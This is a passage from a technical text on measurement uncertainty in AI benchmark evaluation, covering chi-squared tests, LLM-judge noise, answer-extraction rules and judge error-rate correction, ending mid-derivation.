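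### Nonlinear models and small samples

Andrae (2010), in *Error estimation in astronomy*, criticises a published analysis for rescaling its errors until reduced chi-squared equalled 1, which assumes that the model is correct. If a straight line fits badly because the true relationship is a curve, rescaling enlarges the error bars until the wrong model appears to fit. *Statistical Error analysis of Nucleon-Nucleon phenomenological potentials* (2014) accepts modest rescaling but warns that needing it may be a sign of unforeseen systematic errors.

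Rescaling is also risky with few readings. Andrae's worked example fits a constant to 30 values drawn at random from a known distribution. The chi-squared is 12.4 (a reduced value of 0.43), although the expected value is 29, and he attributes the gap to the small sample. The fit's standard error of 0.57 is almost exactly right, but rescaling would have cut it to 0.37. With only 10 readings, the reduced value has a standard deviation of 0.47, so even 1.9 would not be strong evidence of a missing error. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* describes a Bayesian version of the Birge ratio that allows for small samples by multiplying the ratio by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). This adds 73% to the error with four measurements and 1% with 100.

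For nonlinear models, Andrae and colleagues advise against using reduced chi-squared at all, because nobody knows the number of degrees of freedom. Their example is the curve A cos(Bx + C). If B can be as large as necessary, the curve can oscillate fast enough to pass through all N data points. Chi-squared is then always zero, and so is the true number of degrees of freedom, even though subtracting the three parameters would give N − 3.

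Andrae and colleagues also re-examine a claim that the star GJ 581 has six planets. Reduced chi-squared had fallen from 8.4 with one planet to 2.5 with six, but chi-squared always falls as a model gets more complex. When they compared the residuals with a normal distribution, the four-planet model did better than the six-planet model, though neither fitted well. They suggest the poor fits are most likely because the original analysis assumed circular orbits.

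A plain average has one linear parameter, so its degrees of freedom are simply N − 1 and the nonlinear problem does not arise.

### Sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant

All of a laboratory's readings may share an offset, but another laboratory with its own equipment will probably have a different one. When the two compare results, the offsets become part of the scatter, and a chi-squared test can detect them.

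*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) compares 16 measurements of the gravitational constant. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², the results had a standard deviation of 0.00109, but their median stated error was only 0.00026. Chi-squared was 198 on 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a reduced value of 13.2. Chance alone would rarely take the reduced value above 2. Its square root, the Birge ratio, is 3.6. Two of the results, 6.67554 ± 0.00016 and 6.67260 ± 0.00025, are about ten standard errors apart if their errors are independent.

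Merkatas and colleagues use the term "dark uncertainty", coined by Thompson and Ellison, for error that becomes visible only when someone compares independent results. Some of it later turned out to have identifiable causes. A team at China's Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999. The team had not corrected for the gravity of the air that its heavy masses displaced, or for uneven density in the masses. The corrected 2005 result was 6.6723 ± 0.0009, more than three of the original standard errors higher. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) had to revise a result because it had applied a density correction twice.

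Different methods in one laboratory can also disagree. HUST measured G in two ways in 2018 and got 6.674184 and 6.674484, each with a stated error of 0.000078. The gap is 2.7 times the combined standard error, again assuming the errors are independent.

How much to widen the interval is a matter of judgement. Taken at face value, the 16 stated errors imply a standard error of about 0.00004 for their weighted average. The Birge ratio raises this to 0.00014. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, multiplies the errors by 3.9. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), this is enough to bring every measurement within two of its enlarged errors of the recommended value. Merkatas and colleagues object that a single factor penalises results close to the consensus as heavily as those far away. Their model gives each measurement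 its own dark uncertainty and produces an estimate of 6.67408 ± 0.00024.

In April 2026 NIST reported the result of a ten-year effort to repeat the French experiment. The new value, 6.67387, is 0.0235% lower than the French one, a gap of about ten times the French team's stated error. The lead scientist, Stephan Schlamminger, nearly announced a result in 2022 before he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure.

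The NIST team measured G with copper and sapphire masses, each in two operating modes. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) finds that the four results scatter 2.9 times as much as their stated errors and covariances allow. The differences between the two modes are consistent with one constant offset in the measured torque, which readings from a single mode could not have revealed.

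Understated errors are also common outside gravity experiments. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012) looked at 306 estimates of particle properties and found that 7% fell outside their 98% intervals, compared with an expected 2%. In seven other sets of measurements, the median share outside was 14%. *Proficiency test on the determination of polyethylene and polybutylene terephthalate cyclic oligomers* reports on 34 laboratories that measured traces of plastic compounds in a food simulant. Sixteen understated their uncertainty, having calculated it from the scatter of their own repeated measurements.

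Comparing laboratories' results cannot reveal an error they all make, and it does not show which results are wrong. The Particle Data Group cites earlier work showing that, when one result disagrees with the rest, it is not unusual for the rest to be wrong.

### Why a benchmark average always passes

In all of these tests, the stated errors came from outside the scatter that the test examined. A benchmark has no such error for each item. The evaluator estimates it from the spread of the item scores, using the sample variance s², and this makes the test circular:

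χ² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/s² = (n − 1)s²/s² = n − 1

Dividing by the n − 1 degrees of freedom gives exactly 1, whatever the data.

The model that passed 700 of 1,000 items has a mean score of 0.7. Each pass is 0.3 above the mean and each fail is 0.7 below it, so the squared residuals add up to 700 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.49 = 210. The sample variance is 210/999, chi-squared is 999, and the reduced value is 1. The reduced value would be the same whether the judge had made no mistakes or had wrongly passed 50 answers. Using the binomial variance, p(1 − p), changes it only to 1.001, because the share of passes completely determines the scatter of ones and zeros.

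Physicists can also have measurements without error bars. *Statistical Error analysis of Nucleon-Nucleon phenomenological potentials* notes that it is common in that case to choose error bars that make the reduced chi-squared 1. That may produce a usable standard error, but the chi-squared test can't then check anything, because its result was fixed in advance.

To run a real test, a benchmark evaluator needs a second source of information, such as answers graded by people or scores from several judges.

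## Which grading noise the usual interval already includes

The usual confidence interval is calculated from the spread of the item scores. This makes a chi-squared test of the benchmark average circular, so the average always passes, but it also means the interval already includes an LLM judge's random errors, which are part of that spread.

### Item mean and random part

Miller splits the score on an item into two parts:

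s = x + ε

Here x is the average score the item would get over many runs, and ε is the random part, which averages zero. If a model passes an item in 80% of runs, x is 0.8, and ε is 0.2 in a run where it passes and −0.8 in a run where it fails.

To get the variance of the scores, call the overall mean μ and square the distance from it:

(s − μ)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)ε + ε²

The middle term averages zero because ε averages zero on every item. That leaves

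Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

where σ² is the variance of ε on one item and E means the average over items. Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Dividing by the number of items, n, gives the squared standard error.

Miller uses ε for variation in the tested model's answers, but the algebra works for any source of variation. If a judge might give a different verdict on another call, x becomes the average score over possible answers and verdicts, and ε includes the randomness of both.

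With pass/fail scores, an item with mean x has a random variance of x(1 − x). The total is

Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] = (E[x²] − μ²) + (μ − E[x²]) = μ(1 − μ)

which is the numerator of the binomial formula. The formula therefore covers the whole variance, however much of it comes from the items, the model or the judge. An evaluator who measures the judge's random variation separately and adds it to this total counts it twice.

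### A judge that flips one verdict in ten

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and the model gives the same answers every time. A judge grades each answer incorrectly with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Correct answers then pass with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.1, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%.

The item means are 0.9 and 0.1, and their variance is 0.8² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1344. The judge's random noise has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on every item. The two add up to 0.2244, which equals the binomial variance, 0.66 × 0.34. With 1,000 items, the binomial formula therefore gives a standard error of 1.50 percentage points. This is correct, because over many repetitions with new items and new verdicts, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.50 points. Adding another 0.09 for the judge would raise the standard error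 to 1.77 points and make the interval 18% too wide.

The 95% intervals contain the expected score of 66% about 95% of the time, but they contain the true accuracy of 70% only about 24% of the time. An interval extends 2.94 points either side of the score, so it reaches 70% only if the score is at least 67.06%, which is 0.71 standard errors above the expected score. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.47 points and the score would have to be 6.5 standard errors above its expected value, so the interval almost never contains 70%.

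The judge is equally likely to misgrade correct and wrong answers, but more of the answers are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, it fails about 70 correct ones and passes about 30 wrong ones, which lowers the score by about 4 points. If half the answers were correct, the errors would cancel on average. If 90% were correct, the score would be about 8 points too low. Correcting the shift requires an estimate of the judge's error rates.

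### Errors that repeat

Suppose another judge is wrong on a random 10% of the items but gives the same verdict every time. The expected score and standard error are still 66% and 1.50 points. Each item's mean is 0 or 1, so all of the 0.2244 is variance between items and the random part is zero. A single run gives no way to tell this judge from the flipping one. The usual interval requires errors to be independent from item to item, but they can recur when the judge grades the same answer again.

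Whether a judge repeats its errors does matter if the evaluator asks for several verdicts on each answer. A majority vote of nine verdicts from the flipping judge would be wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, bringing the score close to 70%. The consistent judge would give the same verdict all nine times, so voting would not change the score.

Real judges fall in between. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each judge the same texts three times with the same settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

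| Judge | Alpha, factual consistency of summaries | Alpha, better of two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3 was the most consistent, yet it chose the same conversation in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On the summaries, a majority vote of the three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy against human labels from 79.4% to 80.6% and the distilled DeepSeek-R1's from 69.8% to 72.3%, so most of the errors remained.

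Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated verdicts depend on each other. Seven open-weight models judged ten times whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. N verdicts with correlation ρ are worth

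N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. Asking for more would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 when ρ is 0.50.

### Temperature zero

Evaluators often try to remove judge noise by setting the judge's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so in principle the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict.

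Lowering the sampling temperature can move variance from the random part to the item means without reducing the total. Miller gives an example in which a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, the item means have a variance of 1/12 and the random part adds 1/6. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. The random part disappears, but the variance of the item means rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature to zero also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

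Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a code-understanding benchmark. In comparisons between models at a temperature of 0.8, variation in the answers added more noise than the choice of items. At 0.2, the choice of items added more, but the total noise was about the same.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge whose verdict depends on a single word. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict, so an answer it wrongly fails 60% of the time at the normal temperature will fail every time, while one it wrongly fails 10% of the time will always pass. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, all three judges were slightly less accurate with random sampling turned off than in their average single run with it on.

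A judge can also be stable and badly wrong. In the physics-marking study *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers at several temperatures. When its prompt contained a false solution, its average marking error stayed between 0.358 and 0.369. The corresponding difference between human markers was 0.051.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same answers at temperature zero. The chance that two runs disagreed about an answer ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud servers batch and route requests, but did not test this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges regrade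 15 law-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that, at the normal temperature, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own majority verdict over 50 trials. The medians were only 4% and 6%. The averages are probably higher than on a typical benchmark because the test used 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. It also shuffled their order between trials, so a preference for whichever answer came first counted as inconsistency.

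### Errors shared between items

The usual formula is too narrow when scores on different items depend on each other, as with DROP's questions about shared passages. Another case is MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. A model that cannot solve a question in English will often fail it in the other languages too. Miller calculated a clustered standard error, which adds the covariances between items in the same group, and found it 1.88 times as large as the simple one. For groups of m items with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

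1 + (m − 1)ρ

so the MGSM result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading benchmark. Clustering can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000 for votes on Arena, where people rarely submit the same prompt.

A judge's errors can cluster as well. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-line checklists. It got 85 of the 1,800 verdicts wrong, and 25 of those errors were on 5 of the 130 checklist lines. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu resampled whole questions instead and got an interval from 2.6% to 6.9%, more than twice as wide. The errors were also mostly in one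 direction, with the judge accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present.

A clustered standard error includes judge errors shared by items in the same group. It misses an error that affects a whole type of answer across many groups. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 50 of the correct ones contain a number written in words. If a judge independently rejects each of these 50 with probability one half, the score loses 25 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 passes, or 0.35 percentage points. The usual standard error includes this variation.

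Now suppose the evaluator picks one of two judges at random, one of which accepts all 50 answers while the other rejects them all. The average loss is still 25 passes, but each run loses either none or 50, so the standard deviation of the loss is 25 passes, or 2.5 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 points with either judge, but the true standard error, including the random choice of judge, is about 2.9 points. If the evaluator always uses the judge that rejects the 50 answers, the judge's error is the same in every run and makes the score 5 points too low.

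Wang similarly distinguishes between the random seeds (numbers that start a program's random choices) used to sample answers and those used to train the model. Sampling makes a separate random draw for each question, but retraining with another seed can change the model's answers to many questions together, so the resulting variation in its score does not shrink in proportion to the number of questions.

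Repeated verdicts on the same item also depend on each other. If the flipping judge gives ten verdicts on each of 1,000 answers, the 10,000 verdicts still cover only 1,000 items. Averaging the verdicts for each item reduces the random variance from 0.09 to 0.009, which makes the standard error √((0.1344 + 0.009)/1,000), or 1.20 points. Entering n = 10,000 in the binomial formula would give 0.47 points. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way and calculates the standard error from the item averages instead.

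Evaluation software may also store a verdict and reuse it in later runs. The copies add no information and make the judge look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari did not block this caching and so treats the measured disagreement rates as lower bounds.

### What each interval contains

Besides item-sampling and rerun-only intervals, evaluators can build an interval from repeated judging of the same answers. The three include different errors:

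| Source of error | Item-sampling interval | Rerun-only interval | Interval from repeated judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes | No | No |
| Variation in the model's answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random judge errors, independent between items | Yes | Yes, if the judge grades again | Yes |
| Judge errors that recur on the same item, independent between items | Yes | No | No |
| Recurring judge errors shared by related items | Only with clustered standard errors | No | No |
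| Misreading of a whole type of answer | No | No | No |
| Average shift, such as from 70% to 66% | No | No | No |

For the flipping judge, the standard error from reruns is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 points, compared with 1.50 points from the spread across items. For the consistent judge, the rerun standard error is zero, even though 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Some published reports still use rerun-only intervals.

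A few reruns also give an unreliable estimate of the rerun variance if the evaluator compares only the total scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, calculating the variance for each item and then averaging gives an estimate whose own variance is about 500 times smaller than when using total scores. But this method assumes that the items vary independently, so it misses anything that raises or lowers the scores of a whole run.

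### How large the parts are

Wang's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), uses results from 150 model versions to estimate how much the choice of items adds to the standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error of a single score is typically 2.2 points, and the choice of tasks alone accounts for 1.8. Variances add, so the remainder is √(2.2² − 1.8²), or about 1.3 points. An interval based only on reruns would be about 40% narrower than one that also includes the choice of tasks.

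Answer noise becomes larger than item noise when two models take the same test, because similar models tend to fail the same items. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, of which the choice of items accounts for only 0.22. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, item noise in these differences was typically less than half the answer noise.

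Ayyagari's disagreement rates can be used to estimate how much of the variance comes from the judge's random errors. If a judge passes an answer with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreement rate was 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. On a pass/fail benchmark, that rate would correspond to a variance of about 0.025. At a score of 70% the total variance is 0.21, so the judge's random errors would account for about 12% of it. Eliminating them would reduce the standard error with 1,000 items from 1.45 to 1.36 points. At the highest disagreement rate, 9.7%, eliminating them would reduce it to 1.27 points.

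Ayyagari also tested how much judge noise affects a ranking of ten models. A pair of neighbours in the ranking counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of resampled data sets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, judge noise alone left three of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved. Resampling the prompts left six unresolved, with or without judge noise added. Adding judge noise to prompt resampling increased the number of unresolved pairs in only one of seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and only by one pair.

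## Answer extraction: a fixed rule that shifts the score

A rule-based extraction program always gets the same result from the same text, whereas an LLM judge may change its verdict from one call to the next. Rerunning the program on stored responses therefore shows no variance. But another reasonable rule can give a different score, and the difference can be much larger than the usual confidence interval.

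### Patterns and fallbacks

Many extraction programs try several patterns in order of reliability. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, told models to put the final answer in a typeset box. Their program looks for the box first, then phrases such as "The answer is", then code blocks and other formatting. If all fail, it applies rules specific to the task. They report a success rate of 98.7%.

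A pattern can also match and return the wrong answer. One rule in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) finds the words "The best answer is" and takes the next capital letter from A to D. It correctly extracts B from "The best answer is (B)", but it would extract C from "The best answer is Choice B".

When no extraction pattern matches an answer, the fallback rule determines its score. Suppose a program processes answers to 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. It can read 950 of them, and 700 of those are correct. It cannot read the other 50.

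| Fallback for the 50 unreadable answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Mark them wrong | 70.0% |
| Drop them from the average | 73.7% |
| Pick an option at random | 71.3% on average |
| Pick the option closest in spelling | Between 70% and 75% |
| Ask a language model what the answer was | Between 70% and 75% |

All of these are in use. The scorer in *ABCD* (2026) picks a random option, while the one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops the item. A language model used to extract answers can understand unusual wording, but it may also solve the problem itself. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) notes that GPT-4o occasionally did this when the tested model's response was unclear, so the researchers showed it the response without the question.

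### Three rules, one set of responses

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and scored the saved responses with three rules:

| Rule | Score | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 90.37% | 88.8% to 92.0% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% | 86.1% to 89.6% |
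| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a final equals sign | 54.59% | 51.9% to 57.3% |

The loosest rule did worst because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The marker rule missed some answers because the model kept writing after the marker or gave its final value elsewhere.

As with the flipping judge, each interval includes the scatter that extraction errors add but not the average loss they cause.

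### Eight official scorers

Hasan and Lwowski tested how much the fallback matters on eight published benchmarks that ask questions about images. They ran five open models, each small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card, and stored the responses. They then applied each benchmark's official scorer and measured how many points its fallback added compared with marking unreadable answers wrong. The ranges in this table cover the five models:

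| Benchmark | Official fallback | Unreadable responses | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD (industrial defects) | Closest spelling | 0–37% | 0–22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA (medical images) | Closest spelling | 1–39% | 0.5–8.3 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | Closest spelling | 0–61% | 0–9.7 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | Random option | 4–27% | 0.7–8.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Random option | 7–84% | 2.7–30.3 |
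| POPE (objects in photographs) | "Yes" | 0–5% | 0–2.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | Closest spelling, after a language model extracts the answer | 1–4% | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | Marked wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

On MMAD, three models always answered with a readable letter, so the fallback didn't affect their scores. The other two often described the picture instead, although the prompt asked for a letter. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the official rule and 44.4% with unreadable answers marked wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%, respectively. With MMAD's 1,670 items, the usual 95% interval for these scores extends 2.1 to 2.4 points on either side.

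The fallback affects MMAD more than MMMU, even at similar rates of unreadable answers. MMMU's random choice among several options is usually wrong, but MMAD's closest-spelling rule tends to turn any description into "Yes", which is also the more common correct answer.

Hasan and Lwowski exclude ScienceQA from their 22-point headline figure because the models had mostly answered its questions. The ScienceQA scorer accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and marked the remaining failures wrong, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, moving it from last to fourth of the five models. Changing only the fallback did not reliably change any ranking.

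### Why no rule recovered the answers

Two people labelled 130 MMAD responses from Pixtral and Llama, recording which option the model had chosen or that it had not settled on one. They did not see the correct answers or any scores. They agreed on 38 of the 40 responses that both read. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same task, matched the human label on 127 of the 130.

The official scorer found no letter in 110 of these responses. The models chose an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking all 110 wrong was also inaccurate, because in 17% the model gave the correct answer in words, such as "No."

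A program that looks only for option letters cannot distinguish an answer given in words from a response that contains no answer. A strict rule marks both as wrong, while the closest-spelling rule assigns each an answer choice. Accepting the words "yes" and "no" would recover some answers, but a description of a picture may contain those words without answering the question.

The closest-spelling rule can also lower a score. PMC-VQA's scorer applies it to every response, even after finding a clear letter. For Llama, the rule added 2.0 points as a fallback but subtracted 21.0 by replacing letters the scorer had already read, a net loss of 19.0 points.

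Some evaluators choose the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading its response. On OmniMedVQA, this method chose A for Llama on 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct for only 29% of them. Llama scored 40.3% with this method and 56.5% with the closest-spelling rule.

Better extraction helped more than a different fallback. On MathVista, the closest-spelling rule would have added about 10 points if Hasan and Lwowski had applied it to the raw responses, but it added only 0.9 points after the benchmark's language-model extraction step.

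### Formats and number conventions

Extraction also fails on text-only benchmarks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Medium and large models rarely broke the format on multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended mathematics, parsing failed on more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's answers and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's.

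They compared the resulting scores with the verdicts of an LLM judge, which agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. By that standard, parsing failures lowered Llama-3 70B's mathematics score by 29.0 points. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on reading tasks, but its score was still 28.7 points too low because its answers were often too wordy to match the key. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, only 0.5 of them because of parsing failures, and fell about 18 places among the 36 models.

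*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares pattern matching with human grading on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B by 80% to 79%, but the human grader put Qwen ahead by 85% to 80%. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead over Llama-3.3-70B was 25 points with pattern matching and 1 point with human grading. The patterns sometimes missed answers that the models had put in bold, italics or boxes. The report uses LLM judges instead of pattern matching for its main results.

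Differences in number formats between languages cause similar errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines a public extraction program for MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with the same questions in several languages. The program deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops trailing zeros after it. In a French response, it therefore reads "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and a price of "18,00" as 1800.

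A better rule for extracting numbers from answers raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0% and left its English score at 97.6%. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, and the new rule raised its Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%. The original rule had made both models look much worse at mathematics in those languages than they were. Part of the remaining gap came from mistranslated or ambiguous questions. After correcting those too, Peter and colleagues measured 98.4% for GPT-5 in French.

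### Bounds for unreadable answers

An evaluator who knows how many answers the program could not read can calculate how far they could move the score. Let s be the share of all answers that the program read and found correct, u the share it could not read, and q the unknown share of those unreadable answers that are correct. Then

accuracy = s + uq

Since q is between 0 and 1, accuracy is between s and s + u. If 5% of answers are unreadable and the scorer marks them wrong, a score of 70% means an accuracy between 70% and 75%, before accounting for sampling error. Every score in the table of fallbacks is within this range.

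To include sampling error, the evaluator can subtract 1.96 standard errors from the lower score, 70%, and add 1.96 standard errors to the upper score, 75%, calculating the standard error separately for each score. With 1,000 items, the range becomes 67.2% to 77.7%. With 10,000, it is 69.1% to 75.8%. Adding items shrinks these margins but not the 5-point gap between the two scores.

The evaluator could instead add a variance term, as JCGM's Guide recommends for a calibration factor known only to lie within certain limits. If all values of q are equally likely, the correction to the score has a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 2.5/√3, or 1.44 points. Combining this standard deviation with a sampling error of 1.41 points gives 72.5% ± 4.0 points, or 68.5% to 76.5%.

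This interval is narrower only because of an assumption about q for which the evaluator has no evidence. If the tested model never answered the unreadable questions correctly, q is 0 for this model and rule, and it stays 0 when the program is rerun. In that case, the interval would contain the true accuracy of 70% in only about 86% of repetitions with new items. The bounds require no assumption about q.

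An evaluator also cannot get a useful variance by trying several rules and measuring the spread. Verma's three scores have a mean of 77.6% and a standard deviation of 20 points, but most of that spread comes from the loosest rule, which evaluators should stop using.

A variance term is appropriate once someone has measured q, the share of unreadable answers that are correct. Suppose a program cannot read 500 of 10,000 answers, and a person checks a random 100 of those 500 and finds 40 correct. The estimate of q is then 0.40, with a standard error of 0.049. The corrected score is 70% + 5% × 0.40, or 72%, and the uncertainty in q adds a standard error of 0.05 × 0.049, or about 0.24 points. If only 50 answers were unreadable, the person could check them all instead of estimating q from a sample.

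Bounds are less useful when extraction fails often. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), extraction failed on 13.33% of Gemma-3-4B's English responses and 97.99% of its Korean ones, so the bounds for Korean would cover almost the whole scale. The researchers marked the failures wrong, partly because they considered following the format part of the skill, but they also improved the Korean extraction and rescored the responses.

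Hasan and Lwowski suggest reporting the scores under two rules, which gives a range of 44.4% to 65.6% for Pixtral on MMAD. They call it a "policy-sensitivity interval" and warn that it does not bound the true accuracy, since both rules can mark the same correct answer wrong. The program could not read 29.3% of Pixtral's answers, so the formula above gives a wider range, from 44.4% to 73.7%. That range still assumes that the program read all the other answers correctly.

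### Strong models and reasoning traces

Unreadable answers hardly matter if strong models nearly always follow the requested format. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used a language model and a set of patterns to extract 101,977 of 102,048 answers, so the bounds for such a test would be only 0.07 points wide. For most models in *ABCD*, the main patterns extracted answers from about 98% of responses. For two DeepSeek models, the first pattern extracted answers from only 70–80% of responses, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

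Formatting can still affect the scores of recent frontier models when a task has a complicated answer format. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Many of these require a list of answers, which the scorer compares with the key by position, so one extra line can make all the later answers wrong. The researchers scored the responses before and after removing superficial faults such as item labels:

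| Model | Original score | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |

Cleaning moved Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6. The contest had only 14 tasks, so a fault in one response could change a score substantially. On Linguini, an older set of linguistics puzzles, 99.4% of Gemini's responses already had the expected line format, yet cleaning raised Gemini's score from 26.0 to 50.8. That gain may be somewhat inflated, since Sánchez and colleagues had used Linguini to develop the cleaning program.

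Reasoning models create another problem, because their responses may mention several possible answers before the final one. When Hasan and Lwowski ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MMAD, the scorer found a letter in every response, but the model often repeated the list of options while reasoning. Of the 13 scoring programs released with MMAD, 11 keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. Keeping the last letter gave a score of 78.4%, compared with 68.9% for keeping the first. The last letter agreed with the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses where Hasan and Lwowski could compare them.

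*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) also reports that results for five reasoning models depended significantly on which of five extraction rules the researchers used. On MMAD, the failure rate was zero under both rules, so the bounds would have had no width at either score, even though the two scores differed by 9.5 points. Hasan and Lwowski therefore recommend that benchmarks report where in the response the program searches and which match it keeps, as well as how often it finds nothing.

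## Judge error rates: correcting a score and its interval

An extraction program at least flags the answers it cannot read, so a person can check a sample of them and correct the score. An LLM judge's mistakes are harder to find because a wrong verdict looks the same as a correct one. To measure how often the judge is wrong, evaluators have people grade some of the answers it has already graded, which are called the calibration set.

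### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A judge can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it fails. Suppose people label a calibration set of 200 answers and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. If the judge passes 90 of the correct answers and fails 80 of the wrong ones, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.8.

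Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, because its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct. In the example, J is 0.7.

### From the judged score back to accuracy

Let θ be the share of answers that are really correct. The judge passes a share q₁ of these and a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the expected judged score is

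p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = Jθ + (1 − q₀)

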